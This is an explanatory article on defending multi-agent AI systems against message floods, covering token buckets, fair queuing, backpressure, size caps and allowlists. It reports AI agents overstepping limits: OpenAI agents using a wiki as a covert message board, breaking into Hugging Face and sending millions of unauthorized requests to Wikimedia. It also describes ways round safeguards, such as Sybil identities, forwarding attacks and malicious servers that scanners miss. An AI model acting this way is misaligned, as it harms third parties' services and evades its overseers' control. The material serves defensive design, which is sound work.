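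The log also gives a rough idea of how much reading a shared page can cause. In June, the wiki received 380,901 requests from internet addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-fetching tool, or at least 22 for each edit the agents made. Some requests may have come from other users of the tool, and a request doesn't show how much of the page went into a model's context window.

The wiki seems to have remained useful to the thousands of agents using it, even though the same posts flooded one person. The agents could look up the page they wanted and ignore the rest, which a broadcast channel would not have allowed.

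Von Arx and colleagues attributed the posts to agents that OpenAI was running internally, for several reasons:

- Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Microsoft's Azure cloud, one of the services on which OpenAI runs its models, was the source of 98.5% of the edits.
- OpenAI's fetching tool usually requested a page within minutes of an edit.
- Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters began reading the wiki on 21 June, a day before the posting stopped.

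The researchers could read only the agents' posts, not their internal reasoning, and were unsure whether the task was part of training or testing.

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). In its full statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company wrote that it had considered this a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, similar to cases it had already disclosed. It promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Fortune (2026) noted that the statement omitted what the company had known about the wiki and when.

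### Servers under load

The wiki stayed online, but sustained high-volume activity by agents made an internal server for software packages, which they shared, unavailable late on 4 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory attacks that agents can overload a shared component without anyone asking them to. But it is weaker evidence that messages can cause an overload, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the load came from messages, and most of it may have come from other uses of the server.

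Later that month, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files to a shared board in about five days, an average of nine or ten a minute, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Agents can also flood services that belong to other people. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had traced millions of automated requests to OpenAI's agents. These included hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a large public database. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had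 used its systems to coordinate, so this was a flood of a shared service rather than a channel between agents.

The link to the outage is only a possibility, and a busy public service has many other sources of load. OpenAI said it appreciated the detailed findings and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The foundation's complaint about cost is more definite, because it is already paying for extra servers and staff time. It also had to work out whose agents had sent the requests.

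## What do rate limits stop, and what gets past them?

A rate limit caps how many messages, or how much text, a sender may send in a given time. It works well against one agent that posts too often under one name, but does little against a slow, endless exchange or many senders who each obey the limit. A carelessly set limit can also cut off the agents that a flood is hurting.

### The token bucket

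A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its "tokens" are not the units of text that a language model reads. They are permits to send, and the University of Western Australia's *Traffic Shaping* calls them "permit tokens". For each sender, the hub follows four steps:

1. It starts a count, the "bucket", at its maximum of *b* permits.
2. It adds *r* permits a minute and discards any that would take the count above *b*.
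3. When a message arrives, it removes one permit and lets the message through.
4. If no permit is left, it delays, drops or marks the message.

A sender starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rt* more in *t* minutes. Each message costs one, so

messages in *t* minutes ≤ *b* + *rt*

With *b* = 5 and *r* = 2, the flooding agent in the team of twenty gets five messages through in the first five seconds and then one every half minute. In ten minutes, at most 25 of its 600 messages reach the channel. After the opening burst, each reader receives about 6,000 tokens of text a minute, close to the normal 5,700 and far below the 23,400 it would receive without the limit.

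The bucket allows short bursts, which agents need. An agent that finishes five subtasks at the same time can report all five at once. But an agent that has been silent for an hour can't then send 120 messages at once, because the bucket never holds more than five permits.

The hub can delay, drop or mark the other 575 messages. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, lists these three options in step 4. If the hub delays the messages, it releases them at two a minute for almost five hours, long after the flood has ended. Dropping them avoids this, but the sender has to learn that they didn't arrive. A marked message can travel at lower priority. In a hub for agents, the host could store marked messages in the log without running any recipient's model on them.

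The right values of *b* and *r* depend on the team. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends measuring how often agents normally message one another and watching for departures from that baseline, but it gives no numbers. In the example, a refill of two a minute gives each agent twice its normal use.

### Counting messages or counting text

A limit of two messages a minute doesn't restrict their length. Two messages of 18,000 tokens each would give every reader more text than the 60 short ones did. The hub can instead require one permit per token of text. A bucket that holds 1,500 permits and gains 600 a minute allows the same 25 ordinary messages in ten minutes, but it blocks an 18,000-token message because it can't hold enough permits for it.

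A limit that counts only text leaves the opposite gap. An agent could send 600 one-token messages a minute, and each might make the recipient's model process its whole context window again. LARTC, a site about Linux networking, describes a traffic filter that deducts a minimum number of permits for every packet, because even an empty packet occupies the link for a moment. If the same rule deducted at least 100 permits per message, the agent could send only six of these messages a minute after the first burst.

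Another remedy is to run two buckets side by side, one limiting requests and the other limiting tokens of text. Maniak's *Multi-Agent OpenClaw Architecture with a Kill Switch* describes a personal system in which all the agents reach their models and tools through a program called agentgateway. The system's security agent may make 20 requests and use 50,000 tokens a minute. But the token allowance refills all at once each minute, so an agent could use 50,000 tokens just before the refill and another 50,000 just after it.

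These buckets limit how much an agent uses but not how much it sends to other agents, so in a flood the victims can hit their limits before the flooder does. Suppose each agent in the team of twenty had a 50,000-token allowance, the limit counted the model's input, and each model ran once a minute on everything received so far. The victims would go over the limit in the third minute, while the flooder, which doesn't receive its own messages, would last until the ninth. Limiting model use protects the budget, but stopping the flood requires a limit on sending.

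### Agent, pair, channel or hub

A rate limit's effect depends on which traffic the hub counts together. In the table, one agent sends 60 messages a minute and each of the other nineteen sends one.

| Limit applies to | Ceiling per minute | What gets through | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 2 | 2 from the flooder, all 19 from the rest | Many agents that each obey it |
| Each pair of agents | 2 | Up to 38 direct messages from the flooder | An agent that writes to everyone in turn |
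| The channel | 40 | About 30 from the flooder, 10 from the rest | The flood crowds out other senders |
| The whole hub | 100 | All 79 | Any flood the hub can process |

The channel figures assume that the hub chooses at random which messages to admit. Under that assumption, the hub drops half of the useful messages, so a channel limit alone partly achieves what the flooder intended.

A channel limit is still useful when a few senders flood one channel. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that spam had flooded 0.8% of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and that those posts carried about half of all the stored comments. A limit on comments per post would have contained most of this flooding without restricting the other 99.2% of posts.

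OpenClaw, the program behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, limits how many messages each pair of bots can exchange. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, the default limit is 20 messages in 60 seconds, and the program suppresses the exchange for 60 seconds if a pair exceeds it. This stops two bots from answering each other at machine speed. But a team of twenty contains 190 pairs, so up to 3,800 messages a minute, 38 times what the example's hub can process, could pass without any pair exceeding its limit.

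Slow loops also get past rate limits, as the documentation acknowledges. Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation averaged fewer than five tokens of text a minute, far below such a limit. Ending a loop like theirs requires a cap on the total length of the exchange rather than its rate. OpenClaw sets a cap of 4 rounds and 32 turns for groups of agents that answer the same incoming message. If twenty agents all replied every time, the exchange would end partway through the second round.

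Total limits can also cut off legitimate work. In *POIROT* (2026), agents investigate which member of a team caused a failure, and each may call its model eight times before the orchestrator tells it to vote. An agent that needed nine calls would have to guess. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents reason for too long, argues that no fixed limit can both stop waste and let hard but genuine tasks finish.

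### Fair queuing

A hub can also protect other senders without setting a rate limit for each one. With fair queuing, it keeps a separate queue for every sender and takes one message from each in turn.

Suppose the flooder sends 100 messages a minute, enough to use up the hub's capacity. In a single queue, every agent's messages wait in the growing backlog. With fair queuing, each of the other agents gets a turn at least every 12 seconds, and all 19 of their messages get through each minute. The flooder gets the remaining 81 message slots, and only its own queue grows.

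The readers still receive those 81 messages. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains that fair queuing gives an idle sender's share to the others, whereas a token bucket leaves it unused. Sharing out spare capacity makes sense on a network link, but it makes less sense on a channel where every delivered message takes up space in nineteen context windows.

Fair queuing helps more at the recipient's inbox. In the earlier flood of 60 messages a minute, each reader could handle 20 a minute but received 78. If it took one from each sender in turn, it would handle all 18 from the rest of the team and only two from the flooder. A new message from another agent would wait about a minute at most, instead of 29. The reader would get the same result as with the token bucket, without anyone having to choose *r*.

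### Full mailboxes and backpressure

Under both methods, unsent or unread messages still pile up, so a queue also needs a maximum length. Civitas, a framework in which agents communicate only by messages, gives each agent a mailbox that holds 1,000 messages by default, according to its *Messaging* documentation. In the example flood, a reader's backlog grows by 58 messages a minute and would fill that mailbox in about 17 minutes. The full mailbox would hold 300,000 tokens, or one and a half context windows. The documentation suggests using a smaller mailbox to catch runaway senders sooner.

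When a mailbox is full, the system has to discard something or make the sender wait. By default, OpenClaw keeps 20 waiting messages per session and, when that queue overflows, replaces the oldest with short summaries. OpenClaw's *Command queue* also describes options to drop the oldest without a summary or refuse the newest. In the example flood, the flooder's messages would soon push most of the others into summaries. According to Chat SDK's *Overlapping Messages*, its default for chatbots is to drop outright any message that arrives while the program is still handling an earlier one in the same thread.

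Civitas makes the sender wait, which is known as backpressure. This slows a fast sender to its reader's pace without losing messages. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2025) recommends channels with flow control for large or continuous results, but its comparison of six messaging protocols gives no limits to use.

But when senders have to wait, one flooded agent at the end of a chain can halt a team whose other members are all working normally. In Civitas' illustration, a slow summarising agent has a full mailbox, so the researcher that reports to it has to wait, and so does the orchestrator that is waiting for the researcher. If the orchestrator handles one message at a time, it then stops serving every other worker as well.

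Full mailboxes are a worse problem when agents write to each other in a circle than in a chain. If two agents with full mailboxes are each trying to write to the other, neither can finish its current step and make room for the other's message.

Timeouts break some of these deadlocks. In Civitas, an agent that asks another for a reply gives up after 30 seconds by default. Nested requests need different timeouts, though. Suppose agent A asks B, and five seconds later B asks C, each with a 30-second timeout. If C is slow, A gives up five seconds before B does. B's work is then wasted, and A may send its request again into a system that is already full. A longer timeout for A, or a shorter one for B, gives B time to report the problem.

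### Stop commands and urgent warnings

A stop command can't work while it waits behind 580 other messages, so it needs priority. Civitas puts shutdown messages ahead of everything else in the mailbox and raises an error if an ordinary agent tries to send one. The restriction matters as much as the priority, because if any agent could mark its messages as urgent, a flooder could still delay the stop command.

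When a user stops a session, OpenClaw cancels that user's waiting messages before the work in progress, because ending the current job first could start the next one in the queue. OpenClaw also lets urgent work overtake normal work by at most 15 seconds, so a steady stream of urgent work can't hold up the rest forever.

A host can also stop an agent without sending it anything. Maniak sets the limit for a class of agents to zero, so those agents can't call a model or a tool.

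Warnings from ordinary agents are harder to handle. Suppose an agent has just posted five progress reports and notices that a colleague is deleting the wrong files. Its bucket is empty, so it may have to wait 30 seconds to send a warning. A separate small bucket for warnings would solve this. If each agent could send one warning every ten minutes, the team of twenty would produce at most two a minute on average, and a compromised agent could raise only a few false alarms. The host would have to tell agents about the warning bucket, since an agent that gets only a refusal may conclude that it can't report anything.

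### Many identities

If each identity may send two messages a minute, 50 identities can use up the hub's capacity of 100 messages a minute. With more than 50 sending at that rate, the queue keeps growing even though every sender obeys the limit. Readers are overloaded with fewer identities, because 30 can reproduce the original flood of 60 messages a minute.

Bursts add to this. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the general rule that *N* senders, each limited to a burst of *b* messages and a sustained rate of *r*, can together send up to *Nb* + *Nrt* messages in time *t*. With 51 identities, the opening burst alone could be 255 messages, which would take the hub more than two and a half minutes to process.

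In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. This can be easy, as it was on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found that the site had no rate limit on registration, and that its database held 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners. The security researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Moltbook's limit of 100 comments a day per agent would let 1.5 million agents post 150 million a day. If the limit applied per owner instead, the maximum would be 1.7 million.

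Rate limits therefore need identities that are hard to create in bulk, unlike the roughly 3,700 names that agents used on the German wiki. A test that only checks whether the sender is capable doesn't help. From 25 February 2026, Moltbook asked agents to solve a disguised arithmetic problem before a post became visible. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% in the following week. The site relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it didn't keep spammers out.

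In a private team, the host creates the agents and can attach each one's name to its messages. Agents can still get past per-agent limits by starting other agents. If one agent may start three, and each of those may start three more, the fifth generation has 243 members, each with its own full bucket. By default, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on code repositories, lets a run assign work to only one other agent. If the user raises that number, there is a fixed ten-second delay between assignments. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* also describes an optional limit on how often each person can start a workflow, but by default the limit exempts anyone with permission to change the code, so it would not stop an attacker who takes over such an account.

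Helpers should draw on their parent's allowance instead of getting a new one, and the hub needs a limit on the total. Agents can overspend a shared allowance if two of them check it at the same moment, both see enough left for one more request, and both go ahead. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with several agents spending from one budget. They overspent in all 30 runs without a lock, but in none when they used a counter that only one agent could access at a time. That experiment limited money, but a hub-wide message limit has the same weakness if the check and the deduction are separate steps.

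A limit on total traffic protects the hub, and per-agent limits or fair queuing divide its capacity among agents. If the hub doesn't verify identities, an agent can get a larger share by using several identities.

### Retries and reconnections

An agent that gets a refusal may simply try again. Khan collected 63 reports of agents that overran their budgets and describes how a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. (He chose the cases because they had gone wrong, so they don't show how common this is.)

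Refusing a message also takes the hub some work. If a refusal takes a hundredth as long as a normal message, one script that retries about 170 times a second would keep the example's hub fully occupied with refusals, so it is better to enforce the limit in the program that runs the sender, before the message reaches the hub. *Secure multi-agent orchestration* (AWS) also recommends circuit breakers, which stop all requests to a component that keeps failing, then let one through later to test whether it has recovered.

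Software can also mistake a rate-limit refusal for an agent's decision to stay silent. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) studied when agents choose to intervene in online forums. When more than four agents ran in parallel, the model provider's rate limit produced a cascade of refusals, which the study's program recorded as "no response". This affected 82% of the calls in two of the forums. Running one or two agents at a time brought the errors below 2%.

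The end of an outage is the riskiest moment. Suppose the hub recovers and all twenty agents ask to reconnect in the same second. The hub takes 0.6 seconds to process each request, and an agent that gets no reply within five seconds sends another request. The hub answers eight agents in time. The other twelve ask again, but the hub works through their old requests first, and by the time it reaches the second ones, the agents have given up on those too. Twelve agents that retry every five seconds send 144 requests a minute, and the hub can process only 100, so they may never reconnect.

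The usual cure is a random delay that grows with each failure. After the *k*th failure, an agent waits for a time picked at random between zero and

min(*M*, *d* × 2^*k*)

where *d* is a short starting delay and *M* a maximum. With *d* = 5 seconds and *M* = 5 minutes, the third failure leads to a wait of up to 40 seconds, or 20 on average. Counting the five seconds it waits for a reply, each of the twelve agents then tries about every 25 seconds. Together they send about 29 requests a minute, which the hub can easily handle.

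The delay has to be random as well as growing, because agents that failed together and all waited exactly 10, 20 and 40 seconds would also retry together. The first attempt after an outage needs a random delay for the same reason. The twenty requests would take up only a fifth of the hub's capacity if they were spread over a minute. The hub can also discard requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

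Messages saved during an outage cause a second surge. After ten minutes, each agent has ten messages waiting, 200 in all. If the hub delays the excess, the token bucket from the example lets 100 through immediately and the rest over the next five minutes. If the hub drops the excess, it loses half of the messages, even though no agent wrote more than once a minute. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* warns that messages can bunch up on the way, so dropping them is fair only where they enter the network.

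### Defaults and evidence

Most of the published numbers are defaults or one user's choices, not the results of tests.

| System | Setting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, two bots | 20 messages in 60 seconds, then 60 seconds' suppression | Default |
| OpenClaw, group of agents | 4 rounds and 32 turns per incoming message | Built-in maximum |
| OpenClaw, queue | 20 waiting messages per session | Default |
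| Civitas | 1,000 messages per mailbox | Default |
| GitHub | 1 agent assignment per run | Default |
| Maniak | 15 to 30 requests and 20,000 to 100,000 tokens of text a minute | One user's configuration |
| *POIROT* | 8 model calls per agent | Fixed for an experiment |
| Moltbook | 100 comments a day; 3 posts and 20 comments in a new agent's first 24 hours | Rules of a live site |

No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of flooding a team of language-model agents with and without a rate limit. The closest work is by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who compared activity on Moltbook in the week before and the week after each change to the site's rules.

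The researchers found no visible effect from the limit of 100 comments a day per agent. A few days after it began, agents posted 2.2 million comments in a single day, which would take at least 22,000 agents if they all obeyed the limit. The limits for new agents, introduced on 8 February, look much more effective. The average number of actions on an agent's first day fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. The researchers conclude that hard limits work where polite guidance fails.

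The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 between the two weeks. Their total first-day actions therefore fell by about 66%, not 88%. Posts per new agent hardly changed, so total first-day posts rose to more than two and a half times their earlier level. New agents averaged 3.57 first-day posts after the change, above the supposed maximum of three, so either the site didn't enforce the rule strictly or the researchers' "first day" differs from the site's 24 hours. Comments also fell sharply across the whole site, to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, which a rule for newcomers probably can't explain by itself.

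Moltbook's limits on each new agent took effect on 8 February, in the middle of a spam wave. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site received 57,113 posts the next day, and that 89% were spam, which got past the limits and which the site later deleted.

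## What do size caps and allowlists add?

A limit of two messages a minute still lets an agent send two messages of 50,000 tokens each. Every reader in the team of twenty would then receive 100,000 tokens a minute from that sender, enough to fill a 200,000-token context window in two minutes. The flood of 60 short messages a minute took more than eight minutes to do the same. A size cap prevents this by limiting the length of each message or stored item. An allowlist reduces the number of agents a message can reach by listing the permitted senders, recipients or message types, and the hub refuses everything else.

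Rate limits can make messages longer. Claude Code lets an agent in one session write to agents in the same user's other sessions. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, if a rapid burst reaches the recipient's inbox limit, the program refuses further messages and tells the sending agent to wait or to combine the rest into one. If the sender combines them, the recipient's model runs fewer times but still has to read all the text.

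A token bucket that counts the text tokens in each message already limits message size, but a separate size cap is simpler to run because the hub can check it without keeping a count for each sender.

### Bytes or tokens

Bytes are easy to count, and they fill disks and network links. But a context window is measured in tokens, so a cap that protects the hub may do little for the agent reading the message. Claude Code refuses a message to another session on the same machine if it is longer than about a million characters. At the example's ratio of 1,300 bytes to 300 tokens, a message of that length is about 230,000 tokens, which is more than the whole context window of an agent in the team of twenty.

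Bedsheet, a Python framework for agents, has a tighter cap because it sends messages through PubNub, a commercial service that limits each message to 32 KB. Bedsheet's *The Sixth Sense* describes how the framework shortens field names to save space. At the same ratio, 32 KB is about 7,500 tokens of English, so two such messages a minute would still fill a reader's context window in about 13 minutes.

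A hub that caps messages by token count has to know which model will read each message, because models split the same text into tokens differently. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), a study of agents with small message budgets, counts tokens with the model's own tokenizer and withholds the whole message if it is over the limit. If a team mixes models, the hub would have to count each message's tokens once for each model.

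A cautious alternative is to set the byte cap equal to the desired number of tokens. In many models, each token covers at least one byte, so a 1,000-byte message can't exceed 1,000 tokens. But 1,000 bytes of English is only about 230 tokens, so this cap would block the example's ordinary messages. A loose byte cap followed by a token cap works better, because the byte cap rejects huge files without the delay of counting their tokens.

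The right size depends on how many messages one agent has to read together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the condition for an agent at the centre of a star. If it reads *N* messages of *m* tokens each and its window holds *W* tokens, then

*N* × *m* ≤ *W*

If an orchestrator with a 200,000-token context window reads one report from each of twenty agents, the reports can average at most 10,000 tokens, and at that length they leave no room for its instructions or plan. If each report is capped at 1,000 tokens, the orchestrator can read ten rounds of reports before the window is full.

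### Caps on stored totals

A cap on message size doesn't limit how many messages accumulate. An agent that sends two 1,000-token messages a minute produces 2.88 million tokens a day, or about 12 MB. That takes little disk space, but it would fill an agent's context window more than 14 times.

Claude Code queues at most 50 accepted messages for a session to read. It can also hold messages back, for example until the user approves them, and it drops the oldest when more than 100 are held. These limits count messages, so the amount of text they allow depends on the size cap. Fifty messages of a million characters each would total more than 11 million tokens, while fifty of 1,000 tokens each would fill a quarter of a context window.

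A limit on total tokens can also count every copy of a message. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, each agent has 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens for a whole task, and a message counts once for each recipient. With 1,024 tokens, an agent could send one message of about 53 tokens to each of nineteen others. A broadcast therefore burdens the agent that sends it as well as those that read it. The experiment's software also shows senders in advance how many tokens their messages will use, which is useful because a language model can't reliably count its own tokens.

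### What to do with a message that is too long

The hub can reject an oversized message, truncate it, split it, or replace it with a reference to a file.

Rejecting messages that exceed a limit is the easiest option to get right. Claude Code refuses an oversized message before it leaves the sending session and reports the exact sizes, so the agent can write a shorter version. That takes an extra step, but the sender knows that nothing arrived. An earlier version reported the excess messages in a burst as sent even though the receiving session dropped them, so the sender could go on to assume that the receiver had information it never got.

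Truncation lets work continue but may remove important information. Sehgal (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults by reading records of Linux operating system activity. Software had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, before they reached the model. Every cut broke the result's JSON, a structured text format in which a missing closing bracket makes the whole text invalid. In one case, the cut deleted all 128 records that contained evidence of the fault.

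Which field of the result held the evidence depended on whether the faulty process started early or late, and the agent's accuracy split almost exactly the same way. Sehgal leaves open whether the cuts caused the errors. The agent still found the right answer when it had another way to reach the evidence, as Zhou and colleagues' teams did with a second path. The cuts were made to tool results rather than messages between agents, but a hub that cuts messages at a fixed length would also remove text regardless of its importance.

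Truncation becomes a silent failure when the recipient isn't told about it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes how an agent can then mistake partial output for complete evidence, which turns a small omission into a larger error. A hub that has to truncate should cut between records, state how much is missing, and keep the full text where the recipient can get it. Bedsheet truncates large messages automatically and, by its own account, loses data from very large ones.

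Splitting a long message keeps all of its text, but it defeats a size cap unless there is also a rate limit. NanoClaw splits long messages to fit the limits of chat services such as Discord and Slack. If a hub split a 50,000-token message into 50 parts and delivered them all at once, each reader would still get all 50,000 tokens. This could even use more compute, because a host that runs the model once per message would run it 50 times. With the previous section's token bucket, which allows five messages at once and then two a minute, the parts would take about 22 minutes to arrive. The parts also need to be numbered so that the recipient can tell when one is missing.

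The last option is to save the text in a file and send the file's location. Bedsheet recommends this for large data. The message stays short and the recipient can read just the part it needs, but it may choose the wrong part.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared two ways of giving agents the output of a chemistry simulator, whose reports reached 847,000 characters. One put the report directly into the context window, truncated to a fixed length, and the other saved it to a file that the agents could search or read in parts. Across 158 multiple-choice questions, the agents computed the correct value about as often either way, but they gave it as their answer less often with the file, partly because some skipped the report. Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source almost eliminated the problem. Agents that had received the correct value then answered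 with it 99% of the time. A hub that replaces a message with a reference to a file should therefore include a description of what the file contains and why the recipient needs it.

The host also shouldn't open references automatically. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, an "@" mention of a file in a message could make the program attach that file on the receiving side, so a ten-word message could bring in a long document. The program now delivers the mention as plain text, and the recipient decides whether to open the file.

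### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

A size cap can itself stop a system if the software doesn't safely handle items that exceed it. This happened on 18 November 2025 to Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. The oversized item was a configuration file rather than a message, and Cloudflare's network was not an agent system.

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The scoring model needs a file that lists the traits, or "features", it should consider. The company generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all the machines in its network.

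That morning, a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The software reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, over three times the usual number, though Prince describes the file as doubling in size. The size check returned an error, but the program had no code to handle it, so it crashed. Visitors to websites behind the network saw error pages.

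Some customers were still using an older version of the software. It failed silently, giving every request a score of zero instead of crashing visibly like the newer version. Customers who blocked bots based on that score would have turned away many genuine visitors. Neither version went back to the last file that had worked.

Engineers eventually manually stopped the new files, distributed an earlier one and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began. Diagnosis was slow partly because some database machines still produced good files, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed, which at first looked like an attack.

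If a hub crashes on an oversized message, any agent can stop the whole team with a single message. The hub should instead reject that message, notify the sender and move on to the next one. If the oversized item is a new configuration, the hub should keep the old one.

After its outage, Cloudflare decided to check the files it generates itself as strictly as files from users. The cap should likewise apply to the orchestrator, whose mistakes reach every agent. Cloudflare also set out to stop error reports from overwhelming its machines, because its debugging systems had used so much processor time during the outage that they slowed down responses. A hub that logs the full text of every rejected message would have a similar weakness, since a flooder could fill the log with messages that no agent receives.

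Cloudflare later built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. A hub's operator could introduce a new size cap the same way, starting with a few agents.

### Lists of senders, recipients and message types

NanoClaw's rules from March 2026 show how an allowlist can cover all three. The program's main group of agents could send to any chat, while every other group could send only to its own. According to NanoClaw's documentation, permissions also depended on the type of request, so any group could schedule, pause or cancel its own tasks, but only the main group could register a new group. An agent in a family chat could therefore flood that chat but no other.

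These rules governed messages to people's chats. *NanoClaw V2* (Cohen, 2026) announced an April 2026 rewrite that added lasting communication between agents. The host now keeps a list of "destinations", with a separate entry for each direction. If agent A has no entry for agent B, the host rejects A's messages to B. According to NanoClaw's *Build a multi-agent team*, when an agent creates a helper, the host adds an entry in each direction between the two, but helpers can't message one another until an operator adds more entries.

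If one agent in the team of twenty had created the other nineteen, the list would have 38 entries out of a possible 380. A helper that sent a flood of messages would reach only the creator. The creator could still receive messages from all nineteen helpers and send to all of them, so it remains the agent to protect.

The default in scitex-agent-container, another program for running agents, is less strict. An agent and the agents it has started form a group whose members may all write to each other. scitex-agent-container's *sac and orochi* requires explicit permission only for messages between groups. The same team of twenty would have all 380 paths open. This default can keep a flood from spreading to another team, but it doesn't contain a flood within a team.

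A list of message types restricts what agents can ask for. Bedsheet has seven types: request, response, alert, heartbeat (a regular sign that an agent is running), claim, release and event. A hub could accept alerts only from monitoring agents. But every type in Bedsheet can carry arbitrary data, and "event" is a general-purpose type, so an agent could send almost anything under a permitted type. AWS recommends also checking each message against a schema, a definition of the fields it should contain. If the schema for a heartbeat allows only a name and a time, the check would reject a heartbeat with an extra field holding 50,000 tokens of text.

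### What an allowlist can't limit

An allowlist limits who can receive messages but not how many a permitted agent sends. NanoClaw's allowlist is strict, but according to its documentation, nothing limits the rate of messages between agents or detects loops. Two agents instructed to always reply will keep messaging each other indefinitely. An operator can break a loop by requiring a person to approve every message on one path, but if an agent sent two messages a minute, that person would have to make 120 decisions an hour.

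A reply storm is less likely when each message has fewer recipients. With nineteen recipients, traffic can grow without limit once each recipient's chance of replying exceeds 5.3%. Reducing the number of recipients to three raises that threshold to 33%.

Recipients can also forward a message, so an allowlist of direct recipients doesn't contain an attack like CORBA, in which each affected agent spreads the message. If every agent may write to three others, a message that induces its readers to forward it can reach up to 3 agents in the first step, 9 more in the second and 27 more in the third, which is more than the team has. In NanoClaw's default layout, such a message can reach the whole team in two steps, from a helper to the creator and then to everyone else.

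### Lists of approved servers

Zhao and colleagues propose similar lists for the Model Context Protocol. The host would keep an allowlist of verified servers and a denylist of known malicious ones. It could also assign levels of trust, such as high for official or signed servers and medium for community servers. Zhao and colleagues did not test the proposal, but their attacks on existing hosts give reasons for it.

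A denylist alone would be easy to evade. The researchers calculated that a generator with 10 tools and 10 resources (pieces of data that a server supplies) could produce over a million different servers, so an attacker could replace each blocked server with almost no effort. An allowlist would exclude every new server until somebody approved it.

However, approval protects against malicious servers only if the inspection detects them. When Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, one popular scanner detected only 4. A second scanner found many more but missed most of those with misleading text, and each scan took around ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. A server can also change after approval, such as through an automatic update. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) suggest approving one exact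 version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its code, and checking each new version before allowing it.

### Forged and confusing identities

An allowlist fails if a sender can use another agent's name. Any program with a login could do this on the home-automation broker that Zhan and colleagues tested. So the hub has to identify the sender by something the sender can't write into the message.

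In scitex-agent-container, each agent has a secret token that the hub links to its registered name. If a message carries one agent's token and another agent's name, the hub refuses it and reports both names. The exception is an administrative token for the whole machine, which lets its holder send under any name, so anyone who steals it can get past the allowlist. Each machine has its own administrative token, which limits the damage from a theft to that machine.

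Checking the sender when a message enters the hub may not be enough if the message then waits in a queue. AWS points out that encrypting the connection doesn't let the recipient verify a message taken from a queue, and recommends signing the message itself. The signature also lets the recipient detect whether the hub altered the text, as long as the hub doesn't hold the signing key.

Genuine identities can still be confusing. Zhao and colleagues describe a fake payment server called "official-paypal-server", which a model may select over the real one, "paypal-mcp-server". In their tests, attacks using misleading server descriptions succeeded in 94% of trials on average. An allowlist helps because it keeps the fake server out of the model's options. NanoClaw goes a little further by giving each agent its own short list of names, in which a helper's creator is listed as "parent".

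None of these checks detects an attacker who has taken over a permitted agent, because the agent's messages would still carry the right name and a valid signature. NanoClaw's *Security model* accepts that a compromised agent can still write to everyone on its list, and advises operators not to give agents that talk to strangers access to sensitive files.

### Keeping the list up to date

An out-of-date allowlist blocks new agents and leaves old permissions open. A fault in an earlier version of NanoClaw had both effects because an administrator's changes went into the central list but not into the copy that the running agent used. The agent got an "unknown destination" error when it tried to write to a newly approved destination, and it could keep using a removed one until its container restarted. Version 2.0.64 fixed this, according to NewReleases' *github nanocoai/nanoclaw v2.0.64*.

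The work of maintaining an allowlist grows with the number of permitted paths. If every agent may write to every other, adding a twenty-first agent takes 40 new entries, but in NanoClaw's default layout it takes 2. When an operator deletes an agent, NanoClaw removes the entries that let it send and receive messages, but the agent's container keeps running until somebody stops it.

Permissions that expire reduce the number of forgotten allowlist entries. Budzyn and colleagues propose credentials that last only as long as the task and that a monitoring system can revoke earlier if an agent behaves suspiciously. However, a credential could expire while a slow task is still running. The agent then needs a clear error, or it might keep resending its result to a hub that refuses every copy.

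### The three limits together

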